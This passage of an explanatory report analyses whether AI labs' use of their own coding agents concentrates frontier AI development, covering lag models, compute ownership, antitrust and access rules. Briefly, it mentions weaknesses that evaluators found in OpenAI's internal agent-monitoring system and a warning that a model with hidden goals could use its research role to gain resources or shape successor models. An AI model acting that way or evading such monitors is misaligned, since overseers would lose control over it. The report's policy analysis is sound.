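METR's assessment is some of the best new evidence. If AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the speedup exceeds the limits in the table's last two rows. But the low end of METR's range, about 1.3, would fit the "poorly" row. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic removed the details of that analysis.

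Compute could still become a limit later. In the 100-day example, experiments took a quarter of the time before agents arrived and more than half afterwards. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a wider disagreement among specialists. Some expect AI to take over research completely and speed it up dramatically, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software researchers already use.

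If coding agents make research labor cheap and leave compute as the main limit on research, AI labs will pay more for chips and have less reason to sell compute to customers. Much of the gain from faster research could then go to Nvidia and the cloud companies.

### OpenAI, Google and the models labs keep back

The public evidence on OpenAI and Google comes mostly from the companies themselves and reveals little about their overall speed. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find faults in the model's training and to analyse test results. It also runs enough agents internally to need a monitoring system, and METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in that system during a three-week exercise, according to Bot Mutiny. Google's AlphaEvolve result is more precise, but it concerns one piece of code.

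Labs often use a model for some time before they sell it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it didn't plan to release anything that strong for several months. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Safety testing and a shortage of compute can also delay a release, so a lab that delays one isn't necessarily hoarding the model for its own research.

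Withholding a model for commercial reasons is expensive. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month until a rival matched it after six months, keeping it private for the first two would cost the lab $2 billion. The lab's researchers can use the model either way, so other benefits must justify the delay. Withholding the model frees compute for research, and it stops rivals from using the model in their own research or training a cheaper imitation on its answers. When the freed compute is worth little, the delay makes sense only if selling the model immediately would have helped a rival catch up at least two months sooner.

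Contracts that forbid customers to build competing models are a cheaper form of protection, though some customers break them.

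## Whether labs' use of their own tools concentrates AI development

A lab that uses its own agents to build better agents could pull further and further ahead, until few other organisations can develop frontier AI. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Better agents speed up the research that produces the next model.
2. The best agents are available first, or only, to the lab that makes them.
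3. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute.
4. Rivals can't copy the results fast enough to keep up.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the lab with the best internal model makes the fastest progress on the next one, and could end up with a monopoly unless progress gets harder too quickly. Their paper also shows that a lead can disappear quickly. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4.

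### How well the first three premises hold up

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is the best evidence that agents speed up research. OpenAI shows signs of a similar change. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to Codex merged "very-high-effort" code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Codex is a product, though, so this isn't direct evidence about research. If chips are the main limit on experiments, a lab with a better agent but no more chips than its rivals will gain only a small lead.

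Labs get their best agents first. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar strength, to the public in June. If the February version was already as good as the announced one, Anthropic's staff had a 15-week head start over the public.

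But a lab that sells its agent usually helps its competitors' engineers too. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* relays a report that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to Google's own tools. Several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch.

The third premise is what You and Bye call the "compute feedback loop". OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, as its revenue and funding grew rapidly. But the loop didn't protect OpenAI's lead in revenue, because Anthropic's revenue run rate overtook OpenAI's in 2026 even though Anthropic had about a third less compute at the end of 2025. Labs can also pay for compute without selling much AI. Google and Meta can use their advertising profits, and investors will fund a lab they expect to catch up.

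### Two labs and one better agent

Suppose two labs each advance by 1 unit a month, and the leader is 6 units, or six months, ahead. A new agent then doubles the leader's pace to 2 units a month. If the follower never gets a comparable agent, the gap grows by 12 units a year. If the follower doubles its own pace six months later, the gap stops growing at 12 units. The leader covers 12 units in six months at its new pace, so the follower is still six months behind.

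More generally, the lag settles at

L = d + (G − d) / s

where G is the original lag in months, d is how long the follower waits for a comparable agent, and s is how many times faster the agent makes each lab. The table gives the result when the original lag is six months.

| Follower's wait | Lag if agents double the pace | Lag at 4 times the pace | Lag at 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5 months | 2.3 months | 1.5 months |
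| 3 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 10.5 months | 11.4 months |

The follower's wait for the agent matters more than the size of the speed-up. If the follower starts six months behind and waits three months, it ends up less than six months behind, however powerful the agent is. With a 15-week wait, like the one for Fable 5, the lag would fall to a little under five months if the agent doubled both labs' pace.

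Even if the lag stays the same in months, the difference in ability grows when progress speeds up. A six-month lead that amounted to 6 units of ability at the original pace amounts to 24 at four times that pace. If customers pay for ability, the leader can charge more for the same head start and buy more compute with the proceeds, which is how the third premise could make the gap grow again.

The usual measure of a lag, how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, would also be slow to show that a leader was pulling away. Suppose the follower in the example never speeds up. Its measured lag stays at six months for the first six months, because it is still repeating progress that the leader made at the old pace. After a year the measured lag is only nine months, although the follower would need 18 months to reach the leader's current position.

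scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. For the best Chinese model in July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months. Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview roughly 9 to 11 months after its announcement, by the same analysis. Forward-looking estimates are less certain, since they assume that each side's current trend continues.

### How much a follower can copy

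The two-lab model leaves out copying. Suppose the follower discovers 0.4 units a month by itself and copies a tenth of the gap each month. With a gap of 6 units, it advances by 1 unit a month, as before. If the leader's pace doubles to 2 units a month, the gap widens to 16 units, at which point copying adds 1.6 units a month and the follower keeps pace. It then stays eight months behind, even though it never gets a better agent. If the leader becomes more secretive and halves the rate of copying, the gap settles at 32 units, or 16 months.

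Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute can make up the difference. It argues that they are unlikely to do so by inventing better methods, because testing a method takes compute too. Larger labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which is still about twice as much after adjusting for living costs.

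Methods spread between labs. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs built their own versions within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release. Even a lab that learns a rival's method immediately, though, may need three months for a new training run. Researchers also move in both directions between large and small labs, and large labs can read whatever small ones publish.

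Training on a stronger model's answers probably helps followers most. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 were enough to give smaller models much of its reasoning ability, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that this shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. A leader can prevent this kind of training by keeping its best model private.

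Some kinds of training may be harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. A lab with few users can't do this, even if it learns how from people who have left those labs.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can test them. Raschka got the three-month lag mentioned earlier by checking how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of benchmarks. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Nobody had released a better open-weight model by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

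The lag depends on the test. It has averaged four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months when models are compared by the length of task they can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly.

Cybersecurity results are similar to the higher of these figures. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that the better of the two open-weight models it tested was four to seven months behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months by October, though the two tests used different tasks.

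Popular benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train for the skills those benchmarks test. In July, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on one popular index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty.

Closed labs can fall behind too. Google trailed the leading Chinese labs on the popular index in July, even though it probably had more compute than any lab except OpenAI. A single release can change such a ranking, however. Korinek and Vipra point out that Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could catch up quickly in 2024.

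These figures allow a rough test of whether closed models are getting further ahead of open-weight ones. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at about three months in October 2025. If closed models had then improved 1.9 times as fast as before, and open-weight models had kept their old pace, the lag would have been over seven months by October 2026. On the broad indexes, it is still three or four months. Open-weight developers therefore seem to have sped up too, perhaps by using the same agents or copying the models behind them.

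The test has two weaknesses. METR's 1.9 figure applies only to Anthropic, so closed models as a group may have accelerated less. The measured lags cover only released models, so if the leading labs keep stronger models for their own staff, the true gap is larger, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By its estimate, Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

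OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so they own much less than they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five labs was using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
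| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI unit | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

No single lab dominated AI compute. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's total, and the five labs together probably used less than half, according to a separate estimate from Epoch AI. Much of the rest runs other companies' services and may be unsuitable or unavailable for training a frontier model, but a well-funded newcomer could in principle rent enough to train one.

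Antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a score of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 1,410 for cloud computing. Further up the supply chain, the packaging of advanced chips scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them.

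The market for frontier models looks much more concentrated when measured by spending rather than usage. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of companies' spending on model access and OpenAI 31%. Those two shares alone give a concentration score of 3,986. Spending is a better guide than usage to which lab can afford to build the next generation of models.

A monopoly in chip-making machines raises costs for every lab without necessarily favouring any of them. It favours some labs over others when the supplier or its government decides who may buy. American export controls already limit Chinese labs in this way. Akimitsu argues that antitrust agencies can do little about such bottlenecks because most are under foreign or state control, and that the main danger is losing the supply rather than paying more for it.

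Cloud companies are a more direct concern because several of them also develop models. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft could use its exclusive contract to strangle OpenAI while building competing models. OpenAI has since added Oracle and CoreWeave as suppliers. But a lab that rents chips from a competitor may struggle to get more when both companies are short of them.

### How many labs the market can pay for

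Korinek and Vipra also explain why AI development might become concentrated even without a feedback loop. A frontier model costs a lot to develop and comparatively little to run, so a market can support only as many labs as can cover their development costs.

Suppose customers pay labs $120 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each lab has to spend $30 billion a year on development. The market can then support four labs. If development costs triple to $90 billion while this surplus doubles to $240 billion, it can support only two.

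Spending on compute to train frontier models had roughly tripled each year before Korinek and Vipra wrote, and they weren't sure whether the market would grow as fast. It did in the first eight months of 2026, when the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled. But most of the money went to those two leaders, which didn't help a third lab cover its costs. Agents could make those costs harder to cover if they lead each lab to spend more on experiments, or easier if they let a small lab do with 50 researchers what used to take 500.

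### What happens when the best model isn't for sale

A model that a lab keeps to itself has no market share, so concentration indexes don't count it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect automated research to create a "winner takes all" dynamic, and labs to respond by selling less of their best AI.

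Beyond prices, they worry that a company with a far stronger model than anyone else could gain economic and political power without the public or the government knowing, which they think could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They also warn that people could lose control of the models. A model with hidden goals could use its role in research to gain access to more resources, or influence the models it helps to build. Korinek and Vipra also expect power to concentrate in the hands of whoever controls AI that can do any cognitive task.

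Stix and colleagues described possible futures in April 2025, and labs have kept selling their strongest models since. Most labs need the sales to pay for compute, though a lab inside a rich company, such as Google DeepMind, could more easily afford to keep a model private. The risk would also grow if investors valued a lab's internal research enough to fund it without sales.

### Controlling mergers

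Merger control can stop a leading lab from buying its closest rivals. American antitrust agencies, under their guidelines, presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the market's concentration score by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. If a lab with 31% of spending bought one with 4%, the score would rise by 2 × 31 × 4 = 248.

Labs can avoid a conventional merger by hiring a company's leaders and licensing its technology, as Google did with Windsurf. Korinek and Vipra argue that competition agencies should also examine investments and exclusive contracts between cloud companies and labs. They favour stronger powers to block deals in advance, because a buyer may learn a company's secrets before a court can undo the purchase.

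Stricter merger control has a downside for start-ups. Founders and investors take risks partly because a large company may buy them out, and a struggling lab may be able to keep its team together only by selling itself. Merger control also cannot stop a lab from pulling ahead through its own research, because there is no deal to block.

### Guaranteeing access

An access rule would shorten the follower's wait. In the two-lab model, cutting that wait from six months to two reduces the eventual lag from six months to four. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading labs' most intelligent tools, along with rules against discrimination like those requiring electricity companies to charge similar customers similar prices.

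A ban on discrimination between customers wouldn't be enough by itself, because a lab could comply while selling its best model to nobody. A stronger rule would have to set how long a lab could use a model internally before offering it to others, and at what price. If regulators set the price too low, labs would have less reason to develop better models. Regulators would also have to decide what to do about contracts that forbid customers to build competing models.

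Wide access is also a security risk. A rule that forced a quick public release of Mythos Preview would have helped attackers find security flaws. A lab could offer early access only to vetted customers, but if it chose them itself, it could leave out its competitors.

Existing law is poorly suited to the problem. American antitrust law rarely requires a company to supply its rivals. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms, but Korinek and Vipra note that a company has to meet the criteria for three years before designation. In the two-lab model, a leader whose rival never sped up would be 42 units ahead after three years, seven times its original lead.

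### Disclosure and outside evaluation

Stix and colleagues recommend that labs describe a new model's abilities and safeguards to selected government agencies before their own staff start using it. Agencies would then learn of a lab's large undisclosed lead months before the public did. They also propose limits on which employees can use the most advanced models, and an internal board to oversee them.

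Some oversight of labs' internal use of AI may not need new laws. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release in most of them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law addresses safety rather than competition, so a lab could comply without revealing how far ahead it is.

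Publishing such information could help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for removing so much from METR's report. Confidential reports avoid that problem, but only officials can check them, and they would be a valuable target for spies.

Outside evaluators can test whether a lab's account is accurate. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models in many cases. Evaluators still depend on the lab for access unless the law guarantees it.

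The timing of an evaluation affects competition. If outsiders test a model for six weeks before its release while the lab's staff are already using it, the lab's rivals have to wait six weeks longer to use it. If the model is an agent that doubles the pace of research, lengthening the wait from three months to four and a half increases the rivals' eventual lag from 4.5 months to about 5.3. Stix and colleagues propose that labs test for hidden goals before internal use begins, which would also delay the labs' own researchers.

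### Public compute and open weights

A government could speed up the followers by paying for their compute. Assuming each H100 costs $2 an hour, matching the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 would cost about $21 billion a year. A tenth of that compute would cost $2.1 billion, but Epoch AI doubts that a lab with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute can compete with them. Even a large public programme would therefore be unlikely to create a rival to Anthropic unless it concentrated its money on one lab. It would also have to bid against the frontier labs for scarce chips.

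Smaller programmes can still help universities train researchers and check labs' claims, whether or not they produce a frontier model. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that used public supercomputers to train a national model, then released the weights, data and training code. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource gives academic researchers access to computing power.

Open-weight models limit how long followers have to wait for comparable tools, even if the leading labs share nothing. Companies can run these models privately, adapt them and keep them for as long as they like. They can also be cheaper. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time.

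But once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks. Epoch AI reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

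The lag that limits a leading lab's market power therefore also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's estimate of this lag for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. A shorter lag means a company that wants an alternative to Claude can get one sooner, but a hospital with old software has less time to prepare for attacks. Korinek and Vipra accept that it may be necessary to limit competition if models become dangerous enough.

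Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. A national ban couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, and foreign developers could keep releasing new ones. Developers may also choose to stop releasing open weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has moved towards closed releases and that Meta has changed its position more than once. If the few companies that can afford to train strong open-weight models decide to sell them instead, their customers and smaller rivals will have to wait for whatever the leading labs choose to release.
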